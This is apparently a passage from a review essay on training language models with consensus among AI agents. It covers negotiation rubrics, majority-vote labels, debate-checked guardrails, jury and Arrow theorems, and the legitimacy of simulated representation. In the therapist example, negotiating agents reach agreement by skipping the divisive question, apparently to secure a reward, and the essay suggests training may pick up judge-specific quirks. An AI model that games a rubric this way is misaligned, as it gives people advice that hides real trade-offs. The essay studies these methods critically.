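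This assumes that a solution good for everyone exists. In one training dilemma, a hospital has a single ventilator and two critical patients, a young parent and an elderly scientist, so one of them must go without it. An answer that admits this and defends a choice could easily score below one that describes the choice as a gain for all, so the rubric may teach the model to hide losses.

The agents' agreement only makes a plan eligible for a score, and the rubric determines what counts as a good plan. Someone who replaced Collective Agency with obedience or profit could run the same procedure, get similar agreement rates and train a very different model. The consensus in this system is therefore better described as a way of pursuing an ideal chosen in advance than as a source of value judgments.

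The score also depends heavily on which model applies the rubric. Anantaprayoon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rescore 100 dialogues that GPT-4o-mini had scored during evaluation. The two models gave the same score 28% of the time and came within one point 82% of the time. The correlation between their scores was 0.24, so one model's scores account for about 6% of the variation in the other's. GPT-5.2 agreed with its own earlier scores 91% of the time, which suggests the disagreement isn't mainly random noise.

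The paper's reply is that only the order of the scores matters in this kind of training, and that the order stays the same when GPT-5.2 does the scoring. Plans that GPT-4o-mini scored 2, 3, 4 and 5 got averages of 2.00, 3.22, 3.42 and 3.58 from GPT-5.2. But an average can rise steadily while the judges disagree about most individual plans, and training compares individual plans. Most of the comparisons are also near the top of the scale, since the mean score during training was between 4.1 and 4.6. There, a full point from GPT-4o-mini corresponds to only 0.16 from GPT-5.2. Much of what the model learned could therefore be preferences particular to GPT-4o-mini.

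### Which answers the judge preferred

For the main evaluation, GPT-5.2 compared answers from three models: the original Qwen, the model trained by negotiation, and a "single-agent" model trained toward Collective Agency without negotiation. It judged some comparisons on Collective Agency and others on how well the answer resolved the conflict. The test used 100 new dilemmas with new personas and 100 open-ended questions. The researchers presented each pair of answers in both orders and dropped any comparison in which the order changed the verdict.

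The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first model won. In the "likeliest words" column, the model always chose the most probable next word, and in the other column it chose with some randomness.

| Comparison | Judged on | Likeliest words | Some randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation vs. original | Collective Agency, dilemmas | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| | Collective Agency, open questions | 51.8 | 63.4 |
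| | Conflict resolution | 57.1 | 63.0 |
| Single-agent vs. original | Collective Agency, dilemmas | 62.6 | 58.0 |
| | Collective Agency, open questions | 68.9 | 68.7 |
| | Conflict resolution | 39.8 | 41.8 |
| Negotiation vs. single-agent | Collective Agency, dilemmas | 49.1 | 51.4 |
| | Collective Agency, open questions | 38.4 | 40.4 |
| | Conflict resolution | 67.7 | 72.8 |

Negotiation training made the model moderately better at resolving conflicts than the original model, but the 57.1% figure is weak evidence by itself because it varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 9.8 points). The advantage over the single-agent model was larger, partly because single-agent training had made the model worse at resolving conflicts. Negotiation training was no better than single-agent training on Collective Agency and clearly worse on open questions.

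The single-agent model is also a poor control for the effect of negotiation. It trained on requests such as planning a family vacation or reorganizing a home office, scored its own answers instead of using an outside judge, and kept the penalty for drifting from the original model. A better control would be one agent answering the same dilemmas for the same reward. Without it, the improvement in conflict resolution could come from practice on dilemmas alone. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the personas, the dilemmas, the negotiation and the training method.

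They also warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and their results support this. The single-agent model needed about 1.7 rounds to agree, compared with 2.1 for the original model, but its resolutions fared worse in GPT-5.2's evaluation.

No person rated any of the answers. Gemini wrote the dilemmas and personas, copies of Qwen negotiated, and OpenAI's models judged both the agreements and the results. The authors list several limitations, including the lack of human evaluation, the restriction to two agents that share one model, and the small synthetic dataset. They recommend using such systems to support human decisions, especially where the stakes are high.

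### The therapist's client

One printed example shows what the judge rewarded. A client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. Reporting it would breach confidentiality and end the therapist's career, but staying silent would leave an innocent person in prison. One agent's persona honors confidentiality, and the other's pursues justice for the prisoner.

The confidentiality agent first suggests looking for an option such as anonymous reporting. The justice agent praises this as "a vital balance" and proposes guiding the client to confess voluntarily, as an act of restitution. The confidentiality agent welcomes that idea, and the two agents start to work out the details. The final answer recommends encouraging the client to confess to the authorities.

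This is a reasonable first step that a human therapist might well try. But the dilemma becomes hard only if the client refuses, and neither agent asks what should happen then. The justice agent had the strongest reason to ask, yet it accepted a plan that leaves the prisoner's freedom up to the person who committed the crime. An agent that insisted on an answer would have risked ending the dialogue without an agreement, and so without a reward.

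GPT-5.2 preferred this answer to the original model's, which proposed an anonymous process run through a legal intermediary. It made the good practical objection that anonymity would make a confession less useful in court, and it criticized the original model for overpromising that the process would ensure exoneration. But the negotiated answer makes the same promise, that its approach "ensures the innocent person is exonerated", and GPT-5.2 didn't criticize it for that. The negotiated answer also leaves out anonymous reporting, which the justice agent's last message had put back into the plan.

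This example illustrates how opposed personas can negotiate an agreement by avoiding the question that divides them, and how a judge looking for synthesis can miss this. One example can't establish how often this happens.

### Majority verdicts as training labels

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) describes Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), a method developed at Meta that uses only the agents' answers, without a negotiated plan or a judge. Three copies of a model each solve a problem, read one another's solutions and answer again. The most common final answer becomes the label, so the agents don't all have to agree, despite the method's name.

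The responses that reached this answer form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group. The researchers tried four ways of training on them:

- The model imitates the majority responses.
- It generates new responses and earns a reward of 1 when the answer matches the majority's.
- It learns from preference pairs, each with a majority response as the better answer and a minority response as the worse one.
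- It learns from the same two groups without pairing the responses.

The two methods that train on whole majority and minority responses usually worked best. They compare full chains of reasoning, so the model can learn from the steps as well as the final number.

In one problem from the paper, three agents must work out how far Sophia can drive on a full 12-gallon tank, given that she needs 4 gallons to refill it after driving 100 miles. One agent correctly multiplies 25 miles per gallon by 12 gallons to get 300 miles, but the other two answer 48 and outvote it. A preference pair from this discussion would teach the model to prefer the wrong solution.

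Such errors are tolerable if they are rare enough. Samanta and colleagues checked 2,226 responses to 742 problems against the known answers. Majority responses were right 68.0% of the time and minority responses 28.1%. Sorting responses by the model's confidence gave a much smaller gap, 51.5% to 33.2%. The majority label is therefore a noisy but useful guide to the correct answer on these problems.

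Training on it produced large gains in small models. The accuracy of a single Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 57.9% to 77.4% on school mathematics and from 22.9% to 46.0% on harder problems. Majority labels worked about as well as correct answers. Some of the improvement came from learning to finish within the 256-token limit (a token is a word or part of one), but most models also improved substantially when the researchers lifted the limit.

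The discussion seems to have helped too. When the researchers trained the same Llama model on preference pairs from a vote held before any discussion, it gained 3.7 points on the harder problems, compared with 17.1 when trained on pairs from the discussion. On school mathematics, the gains were 12.9 and 18.2 points. But the smallest model did slightly better with a form of reinforcement learning based on the vote alone. Still, these results are better evidence for discussion than *Debate or Vote* found, at least for producing training data.

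### Whether majorities are informative about values

All of this support for MACA comes from questions with known answers. The training uses math problems, and the further tests cover science and common sense. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that the method finds moral truths, and there are good reasons not to assume it would.

A majority is informative in mathematics largely because there is one correct answer and many ways to go wrong. Three agents that make unrelated mistakes will usually get three different numbers, so a match between two of them is a sign that they are right. (The jury theorem gives the exact conditions under which majorities are more likely to be right than individuals.) A question about whether to confront a coworker privately or publicly is not structured this way. If two copies of a model choose the private talk, this shows that the model tends to choose it, but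 not whether that tendency is good.

Training on the majority answer can also turn a tendency into a near-certainty. Suppose a model recommends the private talk 70% of the time. If three copies answer independently, the chance that at least two recommend it is 3 × 0.7² − 2 × 0.7³, or 78.4%. If the model then learns to recommend it exactly as often as the majority did, a second round raises the figure to 88% and a third to 96%. Real training is less predictable, and discussion might shift the agents' answers in either direction, but the basic effect doesn't depend on any argument for the private talk.

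In mathematics, this effect is intended. Samanta and colleagues want models to reach the same answer however they reason, and training raised the share of their smallest model's discussions that ended unanimously from 13.4% to 43.4%. On a question that divides the public 70 to 30, the same training would nearly eliminate the minority answer. They list as a limitation that the method can amplify existing biases, and they note that a model needs some ability in a subject before its majorities are useful. It isn't clear how to test for that ability in ethics without first choosing whose judgments count as correct.

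A preference pair built from a majority vote marks the minority response as the worse answer. In arithmetic, a minority response is usually a mistake and so makes a good negative example, but in a moral dilemma it may be a position that many thoughtful people hold.

### Debate under a policy written in advance

Agreement among models is easier to interpret when people have already settled the value question. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) use debate to train guardrails, which are small classifiers that check an AI system's messages against a company's policy. One of their policies forbids disclosing the GPS coordinates of individual employees. The agents debate only whether a particular message breaks that rule, not whether the rule is good.

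A model first writes a difficult test case and its intended label. An "advocate" agent then defends this label and never changes its position, while two judges assess the case independently. The case enters the training set only if both judges accept the label within two rounds. Otherwise, the model rewrites the case in response to their objections, and the system discards it if repeated rewrites fail.

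One printed debate concerns a factual explanation of what an adjuvant does in a flu vaccine. The intended label is "no health advice". One judge at first calls it health advice, but changes its verdict after reading arguments that health advice normally tells someone what to do.

A classifier trained on debated examples reached 85% accuracy on human-labeled test cases, compared with 58% for one trained on unchecked examples and 53% for one trained on examples that a single model had criticized and revised itself. Mazza and Levi attribute the poor result from self-revision to the lack of an opposing view. But they didn't test two judges who vote without reading each other's arguments, so the benefit of debate could come from having extra judges who can reject a bad case. In an analysis of 1,350 debates on another task, more than 30% involved an initial disagreement, a change of verdict or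 agreement on the wrong label. A separate vote would have caught at least some of those cases.

BARRED is the strongest case here for using agreement as a label, because people wrote the policy and labeled the test. Its success is evidence that models can apply a stated rule consistently, but not that they could choose the rule.

An earlier system, described in *Gradual Vigilance and Interval Communication* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2024), used debate for the broader aims of helpfulness and harmlessness. It gave each of five agents a different level of vigilance. When asked where to buy a pet crocodile, the least vigilant agent assumes the request is innocent and tries to help, while the most vigilant looks for dangers and may refuse. Each agent revises its answer after reading answers from two others with clearly different levels of vigilance.

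Zou and colleagues used the debate to improve answers at the time of use and didn't train a model on the results. With GPT-3.5 as the agents and GPT-4 as the judge, the debated answers beat a single agent's in 52% of comparisons on a set of harmful requests and lost in 7%, a lead of 45 points. Ordinary debate without the levels of vigilance led by 18 points. Adding the levels but still letting every agent read every other agent's answers raised the lead only to 21, so much of the benefit depended on which answers each agent read. Here again, the researchers chose the dimension on which agents could disagree, so the debate could balance help against caution but couldn't introduce a different concern, such as the welfare of the crocodile.

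### Rules written by agents and rules found by search

Agents could also supply the principles themselves. In *Constitutional AI*, people wrote the list of principles that a model then used to compare answers. If agents could write good principles for themselves, their agreement would influence every label that came from them. (Other researchers derive such principles from human preferences.)

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) compared rules that agents adopted with rules that a computer search found. The rules guided agents in simulated games but weren't used to train any model, so the comparison covers only the first step, writing the principles. Six agents played one of three games, and every ten turns an overseer eliminated the weakest player. In the self-governing version, the agents began with no rules. Every ten turns, each could propose up to two changes,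 and the agents decided by majority vote. The researchers call this deliberation, but they had switched off the debate phase, so the agents voted on the proposals without discussing them.

The search method came from Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*. A language model repeatedly rewrites sets of rules, a simulation scores each set, and the best ones survive for further rewriting. The score rewards productivity and survival and subtracts points for conflict:

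score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

In the original study by Kumar and colleagues, rules found by search scored 0.556. Rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt scored 0.332, and a short set telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249. The rules found by search told agents to do concrete things, such as deposit resources immediately, and agents that followed them hardly communicated.

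The newer comparison gave these average scores:

| Game | No rules | Rules agents voted for | Rules found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources on a grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Contributing to a shared pool | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

Search clearly scored highest in the first two games, while the differences in the trading game were too small to be meaningful. Search's lead is unsurprising because it optimized the same score used to compare the methods. The voting agents were not told that score, although their prompts asked them to improve survival, productivity and cooperation.

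The result reversed when the researchers changed the incentives. In the shared-pool game, each player has 10 tokens per round and decides how many to contribute. The pool normally grows by half before the players divide it equally, so full contribution gives everyone 15 tokens. The search produced a rule to contribute all 10 tokens every round. When the researchers made the pool shrink by a quarter, full contribution left everyone with 7.5 tokens, but agents under the searched rules kept contributing. They scored 0.477, compared with 0.536 for agents that voted on rules and 0.513 for agents with no rules. Self-government has an advantage over a fixed list because agents can write rules to suit the situation they are in.

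Niranjani and colleagues also emphasize that in 30 runs, the agents never proposed that players pay to punish one another, although the rules found by search for the shared-pool game included such a punishment. They suggest that a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its own members, and that this reluctance explains much of the difference in performance.

The evidence for that explanation is thin. Only the shared-pool game, with ten of the 30 runs, had a dedicated punishment action, and the printed prompt for proposing rules doesn't mention it. By the paper's own measure, no agent spent any tokens on punishment in that game, even under the searched rules. The threat of punishment may have been enough to raise the score, but the simpler instruction to contribute everything could also explain the increase. The agents weren't opposed to penalties in general. In 29 of the 30 runs, they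 adopted penalties for an administrator to impose, such as a reduced share of resources for players who contributed too little, but the simulation had no administrator. These rules resemble a human organization's policy manual, presumably because the models were trained on many such manuals.

### What companies have disclosed

Companies are interested in these methods. MACA comes from Meta, *Learning to Negotiate* from Integral AI and BARRED from Plurai. But these papers describe experiments, mostly on small models, and a company that publishes a method doesn't necessarily use it to train its products.

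Anthropic has disclosed that it uses Claude to write training conversations and rank responses. This is a related practice, but a single model can do it without discussing or agreeing on anything with another agent. Lambert reports that the overall balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, so outsiders can't tell what share of those preferences, if any, came from agents that had discussed the question.

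## What an agreement among models can represent in theory

Developers who train on agreements among models usually say they want the trained model to reflect human values. That phrase has several meanings, and a panel of models may satisfy one but not another.

### Four meanings of "reflecting human values"

Suppose that 70% of a population would confront the credit-taking coworker privately and 30% would do it in the meeting. A model could reflect these people's values in at least four ways:

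| What the model reflects | What it would advise |
|---|---|
| The average or majority opinion | A private talk, every time |
| The spread of opinion | A private talk in 70% of conversations and a public challenge in 30%, or both options in one answer |
| Opinion after deliberation | Whatever these people would favor once they had heard the arguments and each other's experiences |
| Fair terms | Something that both groups, and the coworker, could accept as reasonable |

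Ordinary preference training aims at the average of people's preferences. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this treats variation between people as noise. Suppose 30% of respondents disagree with the majority on a question about workplace loyalty. Filtering out their answers makes sense if they misread the question, but if they hold a different view of loyalty, it removes part of what the population values.

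Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds of pluralism that a model could have. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a particular population would. It has Overton pluralism if it presents every reasonable answer, meaning every answer that a significant part of the public agrees with or that some inconclusive evidence supports. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable.) It has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully adopt a perspective on request, such as that of a religious tradition.

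All three kinds of model require someone to make a choice. A distributional model needs a target population, and it will repeat harmful opinions as often as that population holds them. An Overton model needs a boundary around the reasonable answers, and if the boundary is badly drawn, the model presents fringe views as equal to well-supported ones. A steerable model needs a list of permitted perspectives, and it can reduce a group to a stereotype.

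A single consensus verdict provides none of these kinds of pluralism, unless the agents agree on a text that sets out the disagreement. Defenders of such a verdict therefore have to rely on the last two rows of the table, which concern what people would think after deliberating or could accept as fair.

In an influential argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) suggests looking for principles that people with different beliefs could all regard as fair. A model can't learn what it ought to do just by observing what people choose or believe, because people sometimes want things that harm themselves or others, and people who have had few opportunities may have learned to want too little. Gabriel also doesn't think that developers should look for the true moral theory. Even if they found it, reasonable people would continue to disagree, and building it into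 AI would impose it on them.

Gabriel discusses three ways to find fair principles for alignment. One is to look for what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons, as many do with human rights. Another is to ask what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. The third is to combine people's actual views through voting and public discussion. Gabriel and Keeling's *A matter of principle?* (2025) adds that telling a model to be helpful, honest and harmless gives it incomplete guidance. Those three terms were nearly the whole standard that the raters in SANDBOX applied.

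An overlapping consensus can also be an illusion. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that converged on principles such as fairness and privacy but differed greatly over what the principles meant. Agents can agree just as superficially. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), agents representing simulated people drafted rules for swarms of AI agents in 1,000 discussions. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. To get lasting disagreement, the researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget among competing priorities.

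### The case for machine consensus

The most ambitious argument for trusting language models on value questions is that their training text includes legal judgments, sermons, novels, political quarrels and personal testimony from far more people than any committee could hear. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that models might therefore approximate a "view from everywhere". Rawls sought impartiality by asking people to set their identities aside, which nobody can fully do. A model has no salary, race or family to set aside, but it can represent the arguments of people who have them.

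Neuman offers this as a hypothesis and acknowledges its weaknesses. Companies select the training text and shape the model afterward, and a model may sound wise only because that later training rewards cautious, inclusive language. He calls this "alignment-induced consensus" and warns that one moderate answer can hide several incompatible human positions. A model can also represent a view without giving it due weight. For example, it can accurately summarize the case for arranged marriage and still never recommend one. Discussion might reduce this problem by raising considerations that a single answer omits, as the characters in MATRIX did.

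Another argument is that human labels are a weak alternative. Annotators are few, and Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the people affected by a system typically don't label its training data. A contractor who compares answers for a data company has no more democratic mandate than a model. This is a fair criticism of current practice, but it supports recruiting better panels of people as much as it supports replacing people with models.

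*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest theoretical defense of simulated agreement. Contractualism is the view that people with different values should act on terms they would all agree to under fair conditions. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate, but this is usually impossible. Levine and colleagues argue that people approximate the ideal with methods that take less effort, such as following an established rule or imagining what the others would accept, and that AI systems should do the same. They call the imagined negotiation virtual bargaining.

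They measure an agreement by multiplying the gains that it brings to each person:

mutual benefit = gain of person 1 × gain of person 2 × ... × gain of person N

One example is a New Year's Eve party in a town where noise must stop at 10 p.m. The numbers here are invented. Compared with enforcing the rule, ending the party at midnight is worth 4 to the host and 2 to a neighbor who is also invited, while ending it at 2 a.m. is worth 6 to the host and 1 to the neighbor. The 2 a.m. finish has the larger total, 7 against 6, but the midnight finish has the larger product, 8 against 6, because multiplying favors options that leave nobody with very little.

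The answer depends on the accuracy of the estimates. If a model wrongly estimates the neighbor's gain from the later finish at 2, that option's product rises to 12 and the recommendation reverses. Virtual bargaining therefore represents the neighbor's interests only if the model can accurately estimate the interests of this neighbor, or at least of neighbors in general.

Levine and colleagues tested several models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file without permission. In half of them, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules did badly on those cases, while models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right. But the researchers wrote the answer key themselves, using the contractualist ideal to decide which answers were right. The result shows that models can reason this way, but not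 that the colleague would have consented.

### When a majority is evidence

Panels appeal partly because of the idea that many judges are more reliable than one. The mathematical basis for this idea is the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, the theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly and that voters make their mistakes independently. Under these conditions, a larger group (with an odd number of voters) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows.

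Take five voters who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The majority is right about 68% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

If the five voters are identical copies that always give the same answer, the majority is right exactly as often as one of them, or 60% of the time. Copies that choose their words with some randomness fall between these extremes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on trading signals from language models, uses a standard way to model this, in which all the voters share a chance of being right that varies from question to question. Applied to the same five voters, it gives these results:

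| Correlation between voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 68.3% |
| 0.2 | 63.8% |
| 0.5 | 61.1% |
| 1 (identical) | 60.0% |

Even a modest correlation removes more than half of the benefit, and adding voters does little to restore it. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that with a correlation of 0.1, the vote shares of a thousand voters are only about as stable as those of ten independent ones. It also shows when correlation does lasting harm. If shared training only makes the voters noisier, a large enough majority will still find the right answer. But if it leaves each of them more likely wrong than right on a fifth of the questions, even an enormous majority will get about a fifth of the questions wrong. (Later experiments measure how far models' errors and opinions coincide.)

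Discussion makes agents less independent, because they can pick up mistakes from each other's arguments. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a general tension between independence and competence. Voters often become more competent by drawing on the same good evidence, which also gives them the same blind spots. If a developer lets five agents learn from one another instead of asking for separate votes, the basic theorem no longer applies.

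The larger problem is that the theorem assumes a question has a correct answer, and value questions may not have one. In a chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe this as the theorem's main metaphysical assumption. Someone who believes in objective moral truth can accept the assumption but still needs a reason to think that each model is right more often than not. Someone who doesn't believe in it could redefine "correct" as "what most people in this population think". The theorem would then apply to the models' predictions of a poll, and the obvious way to check those predictions is to run the poll.

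### Majorities that contradict themselves

Alignment data increasingly contains reasons as well as verdicts, and majority votes can produce reasons that don't fit the verdict. Suppose three agents agree that you should raise a coworker's behavior publicly if and only if the coworker is doing it deliberately and a public correction would stop it.

| | Deliberate? | Would a public correction stop it? | Raise it publicly? |
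|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting, because no rule that treats all voters alike and all propositions alike can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments from every possible combination of individual ones.

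A developer who takes votes on the reasons and derives the label from them would therefore train the model to recommend a public correction, while a developer who takes a vote on the verdict would train it to advise against a correction. Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment avoids outright contradiction because it trains on whole responses from the majority group. But the majority in this example is B and C, which disagree about both facts, so the training data would pair one verdict with two incompatible justifications.

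Discussion could give B and C at least one shared reason for their verdict. For example, if B has evidence that public corrections fail in this office, C might accept it. A record of the verdict alone would not show whether this had happened.

Arrow's theorem concerns a related problem with rankings. Suppose three agents rank the options for dealing with the coworker as follows:

- A: private talk, public challenge, let it go
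- B: public challenge, let it go, private talk
- C: let it go, private talk, public challenge

Two of the three models prefer a private talk to a public challenge, two prefer a public challenge to letting it go, and two prefer letting it go to a private talk, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If a developer turned these votes into preference pairs, no reward model could reproduce all three majority preferences, because it gives each answer a single score and scores can't form a cycle.

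The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The rule must follow any preference that all the voters share, its ranking of two options must depend only on how voters rank those two, and no single voter may always get their way.

Under the theorem, groups can still agree, and some voting rules can still be better than others. If discussion leaves every agent with the same ranking, the group can adopt it. The theorem also doesn't cover average ratings, because they use the strength of each preference, but averaging makes sense only if one agent's 6 means the same as another's. Cycles can't arise if the agents place the options on the same scale, say from mild to confrontational, and each prefers options closer to its favorite.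 Agreement on such a scale is one form of what political theorists call meta-consensus, and discussion can produce it even if the agents still disagree about which option to choose.

Arrow's theorem means that a developer who resorts to a vote has to decide which of the theorem's conditions to give up, and that choice can affect the labels. This isn't a reason to reject consensus among models. A panel of near-identical models will rarely disagree enough for the choice to matter, but only because it lacks the differences that make combining people's views difficult.

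### Whether agents can speak for absent people

A panel of models might reach a sensible, consistent verdict and still lack the right to decide. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it as a participant in free discussion. He thinks the "unforced force of the better argument" should settle the matter, not money, status or threats.

On this view, participation lets the people affected correct a mistaken account of their interests or refuse a proposal, which even a good prediction of their views doesn't allow. If a simulated tenant accepts a rent increase, no real tenant has agreed to it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) likewise ties the legitimacy of shared principles for AI to first recognizing people's right to speak about and influence them. Gabriel separates the question of whether a principle is justified from the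 question of whether people have endorsed it. Agents might help with the first. Wielinga and Buijsman, in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that the case for democratic control doesn't rest only on better outcomes, so even a perfectly accurate simulation would leave part of that case unanswered.

Still, absence alone doesn't rule out a proxy, since lawyers and members of parliament speak for people who aren't in the room. But a client can instruct a lawyer, and voters can replace a politician. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) note in *Habermolt* that people in most simulations can't see, approve or correct what agents say on their behalf. They also describe a standard that Jarrett and colleagues proposed in 2025, under which an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with that person present. This is a clear test of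 accuracy, but it doesn't give the person any control.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) goes further, concluding that simulated deliberation differs from real deliberation "not in fidelity but in kind" because language models neither start with varied perspectives nor develop them. That claim about models is partly empirical, and it might not hold for agents that start from the recorded views of different people, though the objection about consent would still apply.

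Defenders of simulated agreement mostly propose a limited role for it. Levine and colleagues want real negotiation for new problems that involve many parties, and suggest that when agents stand in for stakeholders, a committee of people accept or reject each result before anyone trains a model on it. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, favor a theory centered on impartial deliberation. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) raises the possibility that agents with personas could recreate Habermas's ideal conditions for discussion, but concludes from its own experiments that such deliberation is "assistive, not autonomous".

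Another reply is to ask people whether they mind being represented. Anthis and colleagues had 746 Americans help divide an AI safety budget using three procedures. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. They rated the first two procedures about equally fair. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because everyone else in the "direct" discussion was an AI agent. Anthis and colleagues recommend such agents as an "amplifier" of human input, not a replacement for it.

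These results support agents that have first interviewed the person they represent, but not personas that a model invented, like those in *Learning to Negotiate*, because no one authorized those personas to speak.

### Protecting people who disagree

All of these proposals treat agreement as the goal. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that disagreement would disappear if everyone understood one another well enough. They argue that having ways to settle disputes lets societies work despite lasting conflicts of values. If they are right, how a system handles the disagreement that remains after discussion matters at least as much as the discussion.

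Recent work in social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, looks for rules between majority voting, which gives 49% of a population no protection, and unanimity, which lets one participant block everything. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options a society should regard as acceptable, without requiring it to pick one winner. They give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

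A voting rule can protect minorities by giving each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all prefer a large enough share of the options to it. For a group that makes up 40% of the voters, that share is anything over 60%. If five agents consider ten possible answers to a moral question, two of them can block any answer that both reject, as long as both prefer at least seven of the ten answers to it. If those two rank the answers identically, they can block the bottom three, whatever the other agents prefer. A single agent can block only the answer it ranks last.

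Dong and colleagues prefer a variant in which options that more people approve of are harder to block. In their tests on five datasets, including political elections and moral decisions, rules that lacked a protection in theory also failed to provide it in practice.

On questions that divide the public, a veto rule like this would suit alignment data better than a single verdict. It produces a set of acceptable answers, similar to the Overton window of Sorensen and colleagues, and a developer could train a model to avoid the blocked answers without teaching it that one of the others is best. But only the agents on the panel can veto an answer, so the rule doesn't protect a minority if no agent represents its view, or if an agent that does drops it to agree with the others. Bachmann and colleagues argue that the question of whose preferences should count, and how much, itself needs a democratic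 answer.

### What a test has to show

These arguments make the value of machine consensus depend on conditions that researchers can check.

The agents need different views at the start. Otherwise their votes provide little more evidence than one agent's vote, and their discussion has no differences to reconcile. Researchers can test this by privately recording each agent's verdict and reasons before the discussion. Different personas aren't sufficient evidence of different views, since two agents with contrasting job descriptions can still give the same answer.

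The agents also need to respond to reasons. In 5,947 simulated budget discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence on the outcome when they spoke later or were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Instructing them to use structured logic instead of personal stories made no significant difference. A logical style isn't the same as a good argument, but the other effects are hard to reconcile with Habermas's ideal. A more direct test would keep the other agents' verdicts the same but replace their good reasons with bad ones or remove the reasons. If an agent changes its verdict just as often, the reasons aren't what changed it.

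Finally, the result has to match a population that the researchers name in advance, because almost any verdict will match some group's opinion. The right comparison depends on what they mean by "human values". A survey can show whether a panel of models reproduces the spread of opinion among, say, adults in Brazil. To find out what Brazilians would think after deliberating, researchers need a group of Brazilians who have deliberated. To support a claim that the terms are fair, they have to ask the people who would live under them, including those who lost the argument.

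## How discussion changes models' moral verdicts

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) recorded the moral verdicts of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash before and after the models discussed 1,000 contested disputes. The disputes date from early 2025 and come from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The paper was first titled *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* and later *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*.

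The models choose among five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post leaves out too much to tell. They explain each verdict in at most two paragraphs. A discussion ends when all the models give the same verdict, or after four rounds.

### Answering at the same time

In the simultaneous format, two models answer without seeing each other's verdicts. If the verdicts differ, each model reads the other's answer and then answers again.

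| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed its opening verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 35.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

(The paper prints 38.5% for later agreement between Claude and Gemini, but that row would then add up to 103%. The table uses what remains after the other two figures.)

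Most of the agreement came before any discussion, and much of it reflects how often each model gives each verdict overall. In their initial verdicts, GPT-4.1 blamed only the other party in about 80% of disputes, and Claude did so in about 55%. If the models picked verdicts at random in their published proportions, Claude and GPT-4.1 would agree 47% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini would agree 45% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is 0.36 for the initial verdicts of Claude and GPT-4.1 but only 0.15 for those of GPT-4.1 and Gemini.

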